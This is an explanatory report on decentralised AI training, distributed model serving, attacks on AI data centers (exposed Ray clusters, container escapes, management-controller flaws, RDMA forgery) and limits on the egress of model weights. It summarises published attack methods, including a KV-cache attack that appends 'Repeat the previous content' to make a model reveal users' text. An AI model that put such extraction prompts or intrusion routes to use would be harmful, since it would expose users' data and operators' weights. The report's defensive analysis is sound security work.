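Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also simulated what a single rich developer could train over ordinary 100-megabit-per-second internet connections. The developer buys all the hardware and divides it among small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s. A 10^25 FLOP run would need 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, and a 10^26 FLOP run would need 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion. Those totals already allow for computation lost to slow links, but the model from the larger run would still be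 only about as good as one from a well-planned 2 × 10^25 FLOP run in a normal cluster. Small sites can't hold a large enough model, so the developer has to train a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

These results extrapolate from experiments with far fewer sites. If they are roughly right, money and recruitment will limit decentralised training before bandwidth does. Kryś and colleagues estimate that startups in the field had raised a total of about $145 million by mid-2025. Pluralis-8B's public phase gives some idea of how many people want to join. Pluralis received 3.3 million requests and turned away nearly all of them, mostly because the run was full, but the requests came from only 612 internet addresses. A network the size of Folding@home would need hundreds of times as many participants.

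### The case for decentralised training

Supporters see these projects as a way to keep a few companies or governments from controlling AI. Jaghouar and colleagues argue in the INTELLECT-1 report that concentrating computing power creates "significant points of control" and makes misuse more likely. They see openly shared models as the best counterweight, but the people who make them lack the hardware to match the largest companies. They hope that good incentives could make AI training grow as Bitcoin did, from a few personal computers to more than 10 gigawatts in 12 years.

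Avraham and colleagues emphasise ownership. If each participant holds only part of a model, nobody can take all of it, and the group can charge for its use and share the income. Pluralis-8B did not quite achieve this, since Pluralis had machines holding every part of the model. This goal also conflicts with open models. Covenant AI published its weights for anyone to download, which makes it hard to charge for the model.

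A third hope is access to private data. Kryś and colleagues suggest that people and organisations might let a model learn from their conversations, car sensors or security cameras if the recordings never left their own computers. Countries could cooperate on a model without sending data across borders. This may be where decentralised training has an advantage over a large data center, but INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B were all trained on public text.

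Open research can be done without using the public's machines. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a run that the nonprofit began in September 2026 on donated computing power, with its code, experiments and training logs open to everyone. The model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens. That would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B. The run gives the public a model to study, but it depends on one wealthy donor, a kind of dependence that decentralised projects want to avoid.

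### The case against

The main objection is that decentralised training could spread dangerous abilities to people no one can supervise. Companies that now release their weights might stop, and a network of volunteers could then become another source of powerful models. Kryś and colleagues are particularly concerned about the later stages of training, which can add new abilities to an existing model and need less communication. A fully decentralised network would also be hard to shut down.

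They recommend looking at marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do without it, and they don't conclude that governments should oppose these projects. By that standard, Covenant-72B added little risk, because it performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which was already available to download. Epoch AI expects future networks to produce larger open models that trail the frontier by less than their computing power suggests, since better chips and training methods help small projects too.

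Transformer quotes two researchers, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who consider the fears overstated because only about a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model. That is a good reason to doubt that volunteers will build the world's most capable model, but it is less reassuring about abilities that become dangerous well below the frontier. A network would need only enough computing power to train a model with those abilities. At Rahman's prices, a run of 10^24 FLOP, twice the size of Covenant-72B's, needs just $1.6 million of hardware.

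## How models are run across many sites and machines

A finished model is much easier to spread over distant sites than a training run because its copies have no gradients to combine. A copy in Virginia can answer one user while a copy in Ireland answers another. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that dividing requests among complete copies adds no traffic between the copies while users wait.

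A public service has to accept requests from the internet at all hours and start answering quickly. It also needs a full copy of the weights at every site that runs the model. Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights, takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. As in data-parallel training, each extra site holds another complete copy that a thief could steal.

The number of copies will probably grow. ITPro's *Why networking is just as important as compute in AI data centers* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that training accounts for about 60% of data-center spending but could fall to 20% by 2032, as companies shift money to inference.

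### Choosing a server

Once a request has passed the gateway's checks, a load balancer, or router, chooses a server for it.

Simple load balancers send requests to each server in turn. That works badly for long conversations, because the server that handled the last message may still hold the results of processing the earlier conversation. llm-d's *Architecture* describes open-source software that scores servers on current measurements and on whether they hold those results. The software can't always choose the server with the best match, because a queue would build up there.

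*From Inference Engine to Inference Control Plane* (Sisodia, 2026) reports a test in which llm-d's developers balanced the two. On programming requests, the system handled 46,000 input tokens per second, compared with 16,000 when servers took turns receiving requests. Balancing made almost no difference on reasoning tasks, where the servers spent most of their time generating answers.

Routing mistakes can affect many users. In August 2025, some requests for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer prompts, and users got worse answers. The fault at first affected 0.8% of requests, but a routine load-balancing change raised this to 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server. In January 2026, mismatched server settings made a load balancer overload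 some machines, causing about two hours of errors and poor service, according to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026).

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

The chosen server works in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Prefill is mostly limited by how fast the GPUs calculate, and decode by how fast they read from memory.

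The model draws on all the earlier tokens to choose each new one. Every layer computes a key and a value for each token. When the model processes a later token, it uses the key to calculate how relevant the earlier token is, and the value carries the information it takes from that token. Recomputing all the keys and values for every new token would be very slow, so the server stores them in what engineers call the KV cache. This cache is the working state of a conversation, and it grows with every token that the user or the model adds.

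*Topology-Aware Data Movement for Disaggregated GPU Inference* (2026) gives a formula for its size:

bytes = 2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each with eight heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values. For each token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, and each number takes two bytes. Storing one token's keys and values therefore takes 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 516,096 bytes, or about 0.5 megabytes. A conversation of 100,000 tokens takes about 52 gigabytes, although its text takes only about 400 kilobytes.

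Some newer models store much less. DeepSeek v3 keeps one compressed list of 576 numbers per token in each layer instead of full keys and values. *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), from Tsinghua University and Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi chatbot, describes an internal Moonshot model with a trillion weights. In three-quarters of that model's layers, the stored state does not grow with the length of the conversation.

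| Model | KV cache for 100,000 tokens | Time to send at 100 gigabits per second | Time to send at 60 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 52 gigabytes | 4 seconds | nearly 2 hours |
| DeepSeek v3 | 7 gigabytes | 0.6 seconds | 16 minutes |
| Moonshot's internal model | about 1.9 gigabytes | 0.15 seconds | 4 minutes |

A home connection is therefore far too slow to move the cache of a long conversation. Even inside a data center, a router has to account for transfer time. Suppose the server that holds a Llama conversation has a ten-second queue, another server is idle, and recomputing the cache would take 20 seconds. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, moving the cache takes four seconds, so it is the best choice. At one gigabit per second, the move would take almost seven minutes, so the request should wait in the queue.

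### Prefill and decode at different sites

When the same GPUs handle both prefill and decode, one user's long prompt can interrupt the answers other users are reading. Many operators therefore run the two phases on separate groups of GPUs and send the cache from the prefill group to the decode group. *ARK* (2026) lists Moonshot's Kimi service and a published setup for DeepSeek v3 on 96 H100s among the systems that do this. The router in llm-d picks a server for each phase and coordinates the transfer.

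Sisodia reports that one research system, DistServe, could serve up to 7.4 times as many requests by separating the phases. But Sisodia also cites a warning from the makers of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, that separation doesn't raise throughput by itself. Transferring the cache between phases can cancel the benefit. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) reports that for one application in a trace from Alibaba's production systems, sending the cache typically took 1.1 times as long as prefill. AI agents make this worse because each time an agent adds a short result to a long conversation, the system may compute only the new tokens but move the entire cache.

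Until recently, both phases had to run in one data center because of this traffic. With 32,000-token prompts, a single server with eight H200 GPUs produced about 60 gigabits of cache per second running MiniMax-M2.5, a model with conventional layers. A prefill cluster of 512 such GPUs would need an outgoing link of 3.8 terabits per second. With Ring-2.5-1T, a larger model that has mostly fixed-size layers, the same cluster would need only about 170 gigabits per second.

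Moonshot's researchers used their own model to study splitting work between two clusters. One had 32 H200s and processed long prompts. The other had 64 H20s, which calculate more slowly, and handled short prompts and all decoding. The best plan sent requests to the H200s if they had more than 19,400 new tokens, as about half did. A link of about 100 gigabits per second joined the clusters, and cache traffic over it averaged 13 gigabits per second.

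This arrangement handled 54% more requests than 96 H20s at one site, but much of that gain came from faster chips. At equal cost, the gain was about 15%. These totals come from a formula that uses the model's measured speed on real GPUs and assumes requests arrive evenly, so sudden bursts could lower the totals.

Distance matters much less here than in training because the cache crosses the link only once per request. A link of 1,000 kilometres of fibre adds about five milliseconds, while prefill for a 32,000-token prompt took 1.84 seconds. The clusters communicate over dedicated lines or a cloud provider's private connections rather than the public internet.

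### Pooling machines over the internet

People without a large cluster can combine their GPUs to run a model that none of them could run alone. *Petals* (2022) introduced an early system for this. It uses pipeline parallelism, with each volunteer's machine holding a few of the model's layers. The user's computer finds a chain of machines that together hold the whole model, and each machine keeps the KV cache for its own layers.

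The data for one token are only a few kilobytes, but they have to pass through the whole chain of machines before the next token can start. Training can send a whole text through the chain at once, whereas generating 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 trips. If four machines form a loop and each hop takes 25 milliseconds, the data spend 100 milliseconds in transit for every token, so one user gets at most ten tokens per second, however fast the GPUs are.

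*Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) measured how bandwidth and delay affect speed by running Llama 2 70B on three servers over a simulated network. Cutting the bandwidth from one gigabit per second to 100 megabits left the speed unchanged at 2.29 tokens per second, but raising the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100 reduced it to 1.57. In the paper's system, the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it has sent to each machine, so if a machine drops out, its replacement can rebuild the lost cache.

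Later systems do better partly by handling many requests together. The table shows their speeds on real networks.

| System | Model | Machines | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petals, 2023 | BLOOM, 176 billion weights | 14 servers in Europe and North America | 0.83 tokens per second for one user |
| Parallax, 2025 | Qwen3-32B | 7 consumer GPUs in several data centers | 0.40 requests per second |
| BloomBee, 2026 | LLaMA-30B | 3 GPUs in California, New Jersey and Canada | 108 tokens per second across 32 requests |
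| BlockTrain, 2026 | 51 billion random weights | 3 servers in different regions | 24 tokens per second |

Parallax handled 0.40 requests per second, while HexGen, an older system, handled 0.11 on the same machines. Tong and colleagues also report average response times of tens of milliseconds, which are implausibly short for whole answers and may be in the wrong unit.

Chen, Duan and colleagues built BloomBee on top of Petals (*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*, 2026). It splits the 32 requests into smaller groups, so a GPU can work on one group while another group's data are travelling. It also compresses the data without losing information. On the same three machines, BloomBee produced 108 tokens per second, compared with 89 for Petals. That is about 3.4 tokens per second for each request, slower than most people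 read. Its designers intend it for jobs such as processing large sets of documents overnight.

BlockTrain is designed to avoid a separate trip through the machines for each token. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a model that starts with random noise in place of the answer and refines the entire passage in one trip through the machines. With 10 billion weights and 128-token answers, it produced 335 tokens per second, compared with about 2.8 for an ordinary chain on the same machines. At 76 billion weights, the speed fell to 4.5 tokens per second, partly because each answer had only eight tokens. All these tests used random weights, so they measure speed but don't show whether a model of this type and size could write sensible text.

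*A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) proposes a market in which each home computer runs a complete small model, instead of part of a larger one, and sells answers. The buyer can't easily tell whether a seller used a cheaper model, so the market holds each seller's earnings for a week and rechecks a few random jobs. A seller who does 200 jobs a day has 1,400 payments at stake. If a check detects cheating 90% of the time and cheating gains at most one payment per job, checking one job in 1,260 is enough to make cheating unprofitable (1 ÷ (0.9 × 1,400)).

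Busier sellers have more to lose, so the number of checks per seller per day stays the same. False accusations are a bigger problem. Different GPUs can give slightly different answers with the same model, so a check can flag an honest job by mistake. If honest sellers will accept losing 1% of their income to such mistakes, the checks must wrongly flag fewer than 0.9% of honest jobs.

A small network called BeeNet already works along these lines. Lin and Zhang sent it 32 requests, and all succeeded. But every answer came from machines with the same cluster label, so the test provides little evidence about home computers. At BeeNet's prices, an owner earns 5.6 cents per million tokens but would spend about 7.8 cents on electricity if the GPU handled one request at a time. Owners can profit only when there are enough requests to run many at once.

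### Who can see the prompts and weights

| Design | Who could read a prompt | Who holds the complete weights |
|---|---|---|
| One company's data centers | The company, or an intruder on its serving machines | Every serving site |
| Prefill and decode at separate sites | The operators of both sites | Both sites |
| Layers spread over many owners | Potentially every owner in the chain | No single owner needs them |
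| Complete model on a home computer | The computer's owner | Every owner |

A prompt encrypted on its way to the gateway is still readable on the machine that processes it. The KV cache is almost as revealing as the prompt. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) demonstrates three ways to reconstruct a user's text from an intercepted cache. An attacker who has the weights can calculate the text from the cache, or can make caches for guessed texts and look for a match. The attacker can also add an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" and let the model continue. A link that carries caches between sites therefore needs the same protection as the prompts. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes KV-Cloak, a defence that scrambles the cache. Its developers report that attackers then recover only noise, and that the model loses little speed or accuracy.

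Splitting a model's layers among strangers' machines may not keep prompts private. Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever hosts the first layers may be able to recover the user's data. Hosts of later layers can do this too. In *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025), an attacker who knew the model's weights recovered 88.4% of a prompt's tokens in the hardest case, using only the data from the previous machine. Pooled systems mostly run open models, so attackers can usually get the weights. In BlockTrain's design, each block takes the prompt itself as an input, so its host could read the prompt without an attack.

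Users could run a model's first layers on their own devices and send only the intermediate results. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes splitting a model this way between a trusted device and an untrusted cloud server. But *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025) reports successful attacks on the intermediate results of six leading models, including with long medical and programming prompts. Lin and Zhang propose sending outside machines only prompts that the user has agreed to expose and keeping sensitive ones on trusted hardware.

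### What outsiders need to reach

In an ordinary service, only the gateway has to accept connections from the public. The prefill and decode servers, the stored caches and the weights can all have private addresses, because only the router and other internal machines need to contact them. Management controllers don't need public addresses either. But some people who run their own models connect the model server directly to the internet.

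Pooled systems have more points of entry. A Petals user's computer contacts the volunteers' machines directly, and those machines contact each other. Four of the 14 servers in the BLOOM test were behind firewalls, so their traffic went through a relay, a machine that both sides can reach. Lin and Zhang's design uses relays for all home computers. Each home computer opens an outgoing connection and waits for work, so its owner doesn't have to let strangers connect to it.

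Outside data still reaches the machines behind a gateway or relay. A user can't open a connection to the GPU server, but the server has to process the text the user sends. A flaw in the software that handles prompts could therefore give an attacker access to the server, even if it has no public address.

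## Which parts of a networked cluster attackers can reach

Attackers usually start with a machine they can already contact, such as a web server or an employee's laptop, rather than with the GPUs, and use it to reach others. Most published figures on these attacks come from security companies that sell protection against them. Many of the figures also count machines that answered an internet scan, some of which may be well protected or decoys.

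### Public endpoints

A company's website and its model gateway have to accept connections from anyone, so a flaw in either can let outsiders in. The DFIR Report's *Bissa Scanner Exposed* (2026) describes a criminal operation that had left its own server open to the internet. The operation relied on React2Shell, a flaw in the popular website-building toolkit React. Its software could apparently scan millions of targets, and its logs recorded more than 900 successful break-ins. The attackers collected passwords and keys for AI services, cloud accounts, payment systems and databases, then sorted them by usefulness.

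A thief who steals a key for an AI service can use the service's models at the owner's expense. A stolen cloud key can be worse, because it may give access to the machines that run the models. Companies limit the damage by installing fixes quickly, keeping long-lived keys off web servers and giving each key as little access as possible.

Some people put the model server itself on the internet. Ollama, a free program for running open models, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to everyone. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports that 293 days of internet scans found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries, though not all were online at the same time. More than a third appeared only once, and a core of about 23,000 accounted for three-quarters of the observations. About a third of the servers were on the networks of the largest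 cloud companies and another third on telecom and home networks.

Anyone who finds an open server can run work on it while the owner pays for the electricity. Nearly half the servers also offered models that could use tools, for example to run programs or contact other services. If such a model can read the owner's files, a stranger may be able to get their contents by asking the model. Theft of the weights is not a concern here, because most of these servers run small models that anyone can download. Owners can prevent this access by restoring the original setting or putting the server behind a gateway that checks who is connecting.

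### Job schedulers and dashboards

A scheduler decides which machine in a cluster does which piece of work, so it can run code on all of them. Ray is a widely used open-source program that does this for AI jobs. Google Cloud warns that anyone who can send a request to the head machine of an unprotected Ray cluster can run any code on it.

Ray's developers designed it for private networks, and they say in its security guide that operators must provide the isolation. Security databases list Ray's lack of a login as a vulnerability (CVE-2023-48022), but the developers dispute this because they intended Ray to work that way.

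Many operators did not follow the guide. In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) report that their company, Oligo Security, found thousands of compromised Ray servers in its first investigation, published in March 2024. By November 2025, more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet. Some were decoys, and Oligo confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or compromised, so the number of victims is unknown.

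A new group was by then breaking into these clusters to mine cryptocurrency. Ray's scheduler would run the group's software on every machine in the cluster, so the group did not need another flaw to spread. The attackers took only about 60% of the processing power, to avoid attention. They preferred clusters with A100 GPUs, which rent for $3 to $4 an hour. Ray's dashboard showed those GPUs as idle while they were mining. The attackers also searched for cloud passwords.

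GitLab, a site for sharing code, removed the group's account on November 5. Within days the attackers were distributing their software from GitHub instead. When GitHub removed that project on November 17, they opened a new one the same day.

A login gives more lasting protection than removing accounts. *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (Saglam, 2025) announced one that month for Anyscale, the company that develops Ray. When the login is on, each request must carry a token, a long password that the machines in the cluster share. At first, operators had to turn the login on, according to GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025). Ray's documentation says that version 2.59 turns it on by default for clusters that a developer starts on one computer, and version 2.61 does so for all clusters. The token never expires and Ray saves it unencrypted, so an attacker who copies it from one machine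 can use it to command the rest.

Keeping Ray off the internet isn't always enough either. A second flaw let a malicious website or advertisement run code on a developer's computer by sending requests to Ray through the developer's own browser, which was already behind the company's firewall (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*).

Ray 2.52 fixed the flaw, which became public in November 2025 according to OSV's *CVE-2025-62593* (2025). Nine months later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, added the flaw to its list of those attackers are using and gave federal agencies three days to fix it. Companies may not know they have Ray, because it often arrives as a Python package inside an AI project, according to Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026). Some platforms now add the isolation themselves. Red Hat's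 OpenShift AI 3.0, for example, applies it to every Ray cluster a customer creates.

### Containers on a shared server

Cloud companies often run several customers' programs on one server. Each program runs in a container, a package that holds the program and the files it needs. All the containers share the server's operating system, and NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects them to the GPUs.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. One of the toolkit's helper programs had full control of the server but accepted settings from the container it was preparing. A malicious customer could use those settings to make the helper run their own code, then steal or alter the data and models of every other customer on the server. The attack needed only a three-line container file and one small program.

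Wiz's researchers reported the flaw at a hacking contest in Berlin in May 2025, and NVIDIA published a security bulletin on July 15. Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, and operators who could not upgrade immediately could turn off the affected feature. *A critical flaw in NVIDIA's toolkit allows AI container escapes* (Çıtak, 2025) cites Wiz's estimate that 37% of cloud environments were susceptible, which measures how common the vulnerable software was. A US government assessment from July 18, recorded in MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, listed no known attacks.

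A firewall does not stop this kind of attack, because the harmful code arrives inside a container that the operator has agreed to run. Wiz advises companies that use containers to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which gives each customer a separate operating system. Its researchers had previously used similar flaws to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean.

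### Inside the RDMA network

An outsider normally can't send anything to the workload network. An attacker first needs control of a server on it, or access to its cables and switches.

In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger and colleagues found that some network cards issued the keys that authorise RDMA writes in a predictable order, which makes a key easier to guess than its 32 bits (about 4.3 billion possible values) would suggest. The cards also numbered their connections in sequence, and the protocol did not encrypt packets or verify who sent them. In laboratory tests, the researchers forged packets that a server accepted as coming from another machine. They could also access memory without permission and cut off legitimate users. Security software running on the target's main processor may not detect such an attack, because that processor takes no part in an RDMA transfer.

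In 2021, the researchers proposed random keys, separate memory permissions for each connection, and encryption. No publicly known break-in seems to have used these weaknesses. Criminals who already control a GPU server can make money more easily by mining cryptocurrency on it. A state that wanted to tamper with a rival's training run would have more reason to try. An intruder on a server in the job would not have to guess anything, because that server already holds valid keys to the memory of the servers it works with.

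### Keeping tenants apart

The danger is greater when one cluster serves several customers, or tenants. Operators mainly separate tenants by labelling their traffic. On Ethernet, each packet carries the number of a virtual network, and the equipment delivers it only within that network. VLAN labels have 12 bits and allow 4,094 networks, while the newer VXLAN labels have 24 bits and allow about 16.8 million.

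InfiniBand uses a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, and the remaining bit marks a machine as a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members but not with each other, so an operator can let every tenant use a storage server without letting tenants contact one another.

Anyone who can change a server's label can move it into another tenant's network. A tenant who rents a whole server controls its operating system, so the operator has to enforce the labels in the switches or on a network card that the tenant can't configure.

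NVIDIA's BlueField is a card of this kind, with its own processor and software. In August 2026 NVIDIA introduced Scale-In, its name for a front-end network built around the fourth version of the card. According to ServeTheHome, every Vera Rubin system now includes a BlueField card, which used to be optional in servers. In *AI networking adds security* (Albertson, 2026), Shainer, who runs NVIDIA's networking business, says operators need stronger security because they have to keep AI agents inside their sandboxes.

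BlueField-4 handles up to 800 gigabits per second on the front-end network. The workload ports on the same tray carry eight times as much, 6.4 terabits per second, so sending that traffic through BlueField too would slow it severely. NVIDIA says BlueField instead sets the rules and the workload network cards apply them. The operator can then use one set of rules for both networks. BlueField also starts the server and loads its operating system, so the rules are in place before any tenant's software runs.

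NVIDIA claims that tenant software "cannot disable or bypass these controls." This is plausible because the controls run outside the tenant's operating system, but no independent test of Scale-In seems to be public. The cards can also have flaws. *Lights Out*, Moore's 2026 presentation on attacks against management controllers, includes the older BlueField-3 among the devices with highlighted results. Because control is centralized, anyone who took over the operator's policy system could also change the rules for every tenant at once.

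Confidential computing protects data inside a machine, even from the machine's operator. On NVIDIA's H100, the hardware blocks outside access to a protected job's GPU memory, and the GPU and the main processor encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU can also produce a signed report on its hardware and software, which the customer can check before sending any secrets. The data in the H100's memory chips is unencrypted, although people sometimes call this encrypted GPU memory. The protection depends on the chips being sealed in the same package as the GPU.

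| Barrier | What it is meant to stop | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual network or partition key | Traffic between tenants | Attacks inside one tenant's network, or wrong labels |
| Separate policy card | A tenant changing the network rules | Mistakes in the rules, or a stolen operator password |
| Virtual machine | A tenant taking over a shared server | A flaw in the virtual-machine software |
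| Confidential computing | Operators or neighbours reading a job's data | A flaw in the tenant's own software |

### Management controllers

Management controllers operate below all these barriers except the hardware protections of confidential computing. An intruder who takes over a controller can restart the server, replace its firmware or boot different software.

The best-documented case involves MegaRAC, controller software that AMI supplies to more than a dozen server manufacturers. MegaRAC could accept requests without a password if they came from the server it managed. In March 2025, Eclypsium's *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* showed that an outsider could make requests appear to come from that server and gain full control. The flaw, CVE-2024-54085, resembled one that AMI had patched in 2023. Eclypsium confirmed it on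 machines including HPE's Cray XD670, an AI server with eight GPUs.

Eclypsium found about 1,000 MegaRAC controllers on the public internet that might have this flaw or an earlier one. It rated the flaw's severity 10 out of 10 for controllers on the internet and 9.6 for those on a private network, because an intruder who reaches the management network can use it there too. The intruder might be able to send commands to every controller on the same part of the network and make their servers restart endlessly. The controller can also raise voltages high enough to damage hardware.

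Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published the flaw. CISA added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on June 25, 2025, and gave federal agencies until July 16 to fix it, according to NVD's *CVE-2024-54085*. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* notes that this was the first controller flaw on the list. The listing confirms that attackers had used the flaw, but the number of victims is not public. AMI's patch took time to reach operators because each manufacturer had to add it to its own update. Operators then had to take servers offline to install it.

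Tampered firmware can also stay on a server after a rental ends. In 2019 Eclypsium showed that a customer could plant malicious controller firmware on a rented cloud server and leave it there for the next customer. A cloud company therefore needs to check or reinstall the firmware between customers.

Older weaknesses also remain common. IPMI, a protocol for managing servers, can reveal data calculated from a password to someone who has not logged in. An attacker can then test password guesses against this data on another computer, where no limit on failed logins applies. BTW Media dates the published record of this flaw to July 2013. *Researchers find 36,872 exposed server management interfaces* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the security company Lava found the flaw on about two-thirds of the controllers it could reach over the internet. BTW Media notes that operators have long known to restrict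 access to controllers, keep the management network separate and avoid predictable passwords.

TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reports a higher count by the security company runZero, which found 86,000 controllers on the internet. The two companies ran different scans, so the figures do not show an increase. Moore, of runZero, estimates that attackers could trivially take over up to 21% of controllers on the internet and 30% of those on internal networks. These shares include controllers with weak or unchanged passwords.

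In August 2026, runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research* reported new flaws in controllers from HPE, Dell, Supermicro and several other manufacturers, but withheld many details until fixes were ready. NVIDIA's security researchers wrote nine working attacks on controller firmware to measure how serious its flaws were and to test the patches.

Operators usually protect management controllers by putting them on a separate network. On some servers, however, the controller shares the main network port, which saves a cable but puts the controller on the ordinary server network. Moore recommends giving each controller a dedicated port and, where possible, its own virtual network, and turning IPMI off. TechSpot adds that operators should block the server's own access to its controller.

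### Cooling and power

Cooling and power systems have their own controllers, and a rack that draws 140 kilowatts depends on them constantly. If the coolant stopped moving and the rack's heat went into 100 litres of water, the water would warm by one degree Celsius every three seconds:

140,000 joules per second ÷ (4,186 joules per litre per degree × 100 litres) ≈ 0.33 degrees per second

GPUs slow down or switch off when they get too hot, so the most likely result is lost time. Repeated or badly timed power cuts could also damage equipment. Either way, an intruder could stop a training job without touching any AI software.

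Building controls can connect to the computers' management network, as they do in NVIDIA's rack design. RunZero's list of affected products includes power equipment from Raritan. BSidesLV's *Mind The Gap* (2026) maps cooling systems and backup power alongside a company's printers, cameras and badge readers.

*Data Center Infrastructure*, by Nozomi Networks, which sells security for industrial equipment, argues that data-center operators neglect building systems such as cooling and power controls. *Data Centers Are Becoming the New Front Line of Converged Security* (Brooks, 2026) calls for one security strategy across the whole facility. The risk is credible, but there seems to be no well-documented public case of an attack on an AI data center through its cooling or power controls. Operators can reduce the risk by letting building systems send readings to the management network without accepting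 commands from it, and by keeping safety cut-offs and manual controls that don't depend on any network.

### From one machine to many

Once inside, an intruder looks for passwords, trusted connections and shared services that lead to other machines. Moving between machines this way is called lateral movement. Ray's scheduler makes it easy within a cluster, but moving between clusters usually depends on something they share.

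Suppose a company has ten clusters with no connections between them, then gives all ten access to one storage service. The service creates a possible route between each of the 45 pairs of clusters. An intruder who takes over the service may be able to reach all ten. An intruder in only one cluster could leave a harmful file in shared storage and wait for another cluster to open it. A shared library of containers creates the same risk, because several clusters may download and run the same altered container.

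If staff use the same administrator account on every cluster, anyone who steals its password can log in to each one that accepts their connection, even if no cable links the clusters. Developers using Ray could create the same risk by accident. Ray saves a token in a file on the developer's computer and reuses it by default, so a developer who copies that file to two clusters gives both the same token.

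BSidesLV's presentation points out that any machine connected to two networks can become a bridge between them, even a laptop with both wired and wireless connections. A GPU server is always such a bridge because it connects to the workload network and contains a controller on the management network. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp* describes how an attacker could go from a server to its controller over the server's internal wiring, then across the management network to the rest of the fleet. A firewall between the two networks would not detect the first step.

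Companies can make it harder for attackers to move between clusters by giving each cluster its own administrator accounts, tokens and management network. Stolen passwords are less useful if they expire after an hour than if they last for years. Shared storage is harder to give up because research and serving teams need the same models, but companies can give most clusters read-only access. Limits on outgoing traffic may stop intruders from taking what they find.

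### Risks that are special to AI clusters

Most attacks researchers have observed are ordinary cloud attacks. Criminals have long stolen passwords from websites, taken over servers that required no login and used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The MegaRAC flaw affected many kinds of servers. The Ray attackers wanted GPUs for their value, but sold the computing power in a familiar way instead of stealing models or altering a training run.

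Some risks come from how AI clusters work. GPU containers need extra software with deep access to the server, and the Container Toolkit flaw was in that software. RDMA lets machines write into each other's memory with few checks. A few companies also have unusually valuable files, their model weights, that many of their servers must be able to read. A single site serving a model holds a complete copy of its weights, whereas a bank's customer records may be spread over many databases.

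Synchronous training also makes sabotage easier. Shutting down one of 1,000 ordinary web servers removes about 0.1% of the company's capacity, but shutting down one of 1,000 servers in a conventional training job may force all the others to wait or return to the last checkpoint. An attacker who stopped one server every hour could therefore do far more damage to a training job than to a web service. Methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo reduce this risk because they can continue training when a group of servers drops out.

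The public scans provide little information about the clusters of the leading AI companies. They mostly find small, carelessly configured servers, whereas the leading companies have specialist staff and keep their training machines on private networks. But these companies use many of the same products, so a flaw in a GPU toolkit or a controller can also be present on their private networks, where internet scans can't detect it.

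## How model weights can leave over the network, and how egress is limited

An intruder who has reached a model's weights still has to get them out of the data center. Weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the US research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but running such a model costs less than a cent per thousand words. A thief can also run the model without the owner's monitoring or usage limits.

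A company can't recall a copied model, or replace it as it would a stolen password. Models from Meta and the French company Mistral have both leaked, and neither company could undo the leak.

Weights are much larger than most secrets, which helps defenders. A training method can leak in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, but a trillion numbers are too many to pass on that way. Companies can therefore slow a theft by limiting egress, the data that leaves a cluster for outside networks. The limit can work even if the attacker has defeated every other protection.

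### How long a copy takes

The basic calculation is:

time = size ÷ bandwidth

A model with a trillion weights at 8 bits each takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long sending it would take, and how much time a thief could save by storing each weight in fewer bits.

| Outgoing bandwidth | 8 bits per weight (1 terabyte) | 4 bits (500 gigabytes) | 1.15 bits (144 gigabytes) |
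|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds | 40 seconds | 12 seconds |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 19 minutes |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 5 days | 32 hours |
| 12.7 kilobits per second | 20 years | 10 years | 2.9 years |

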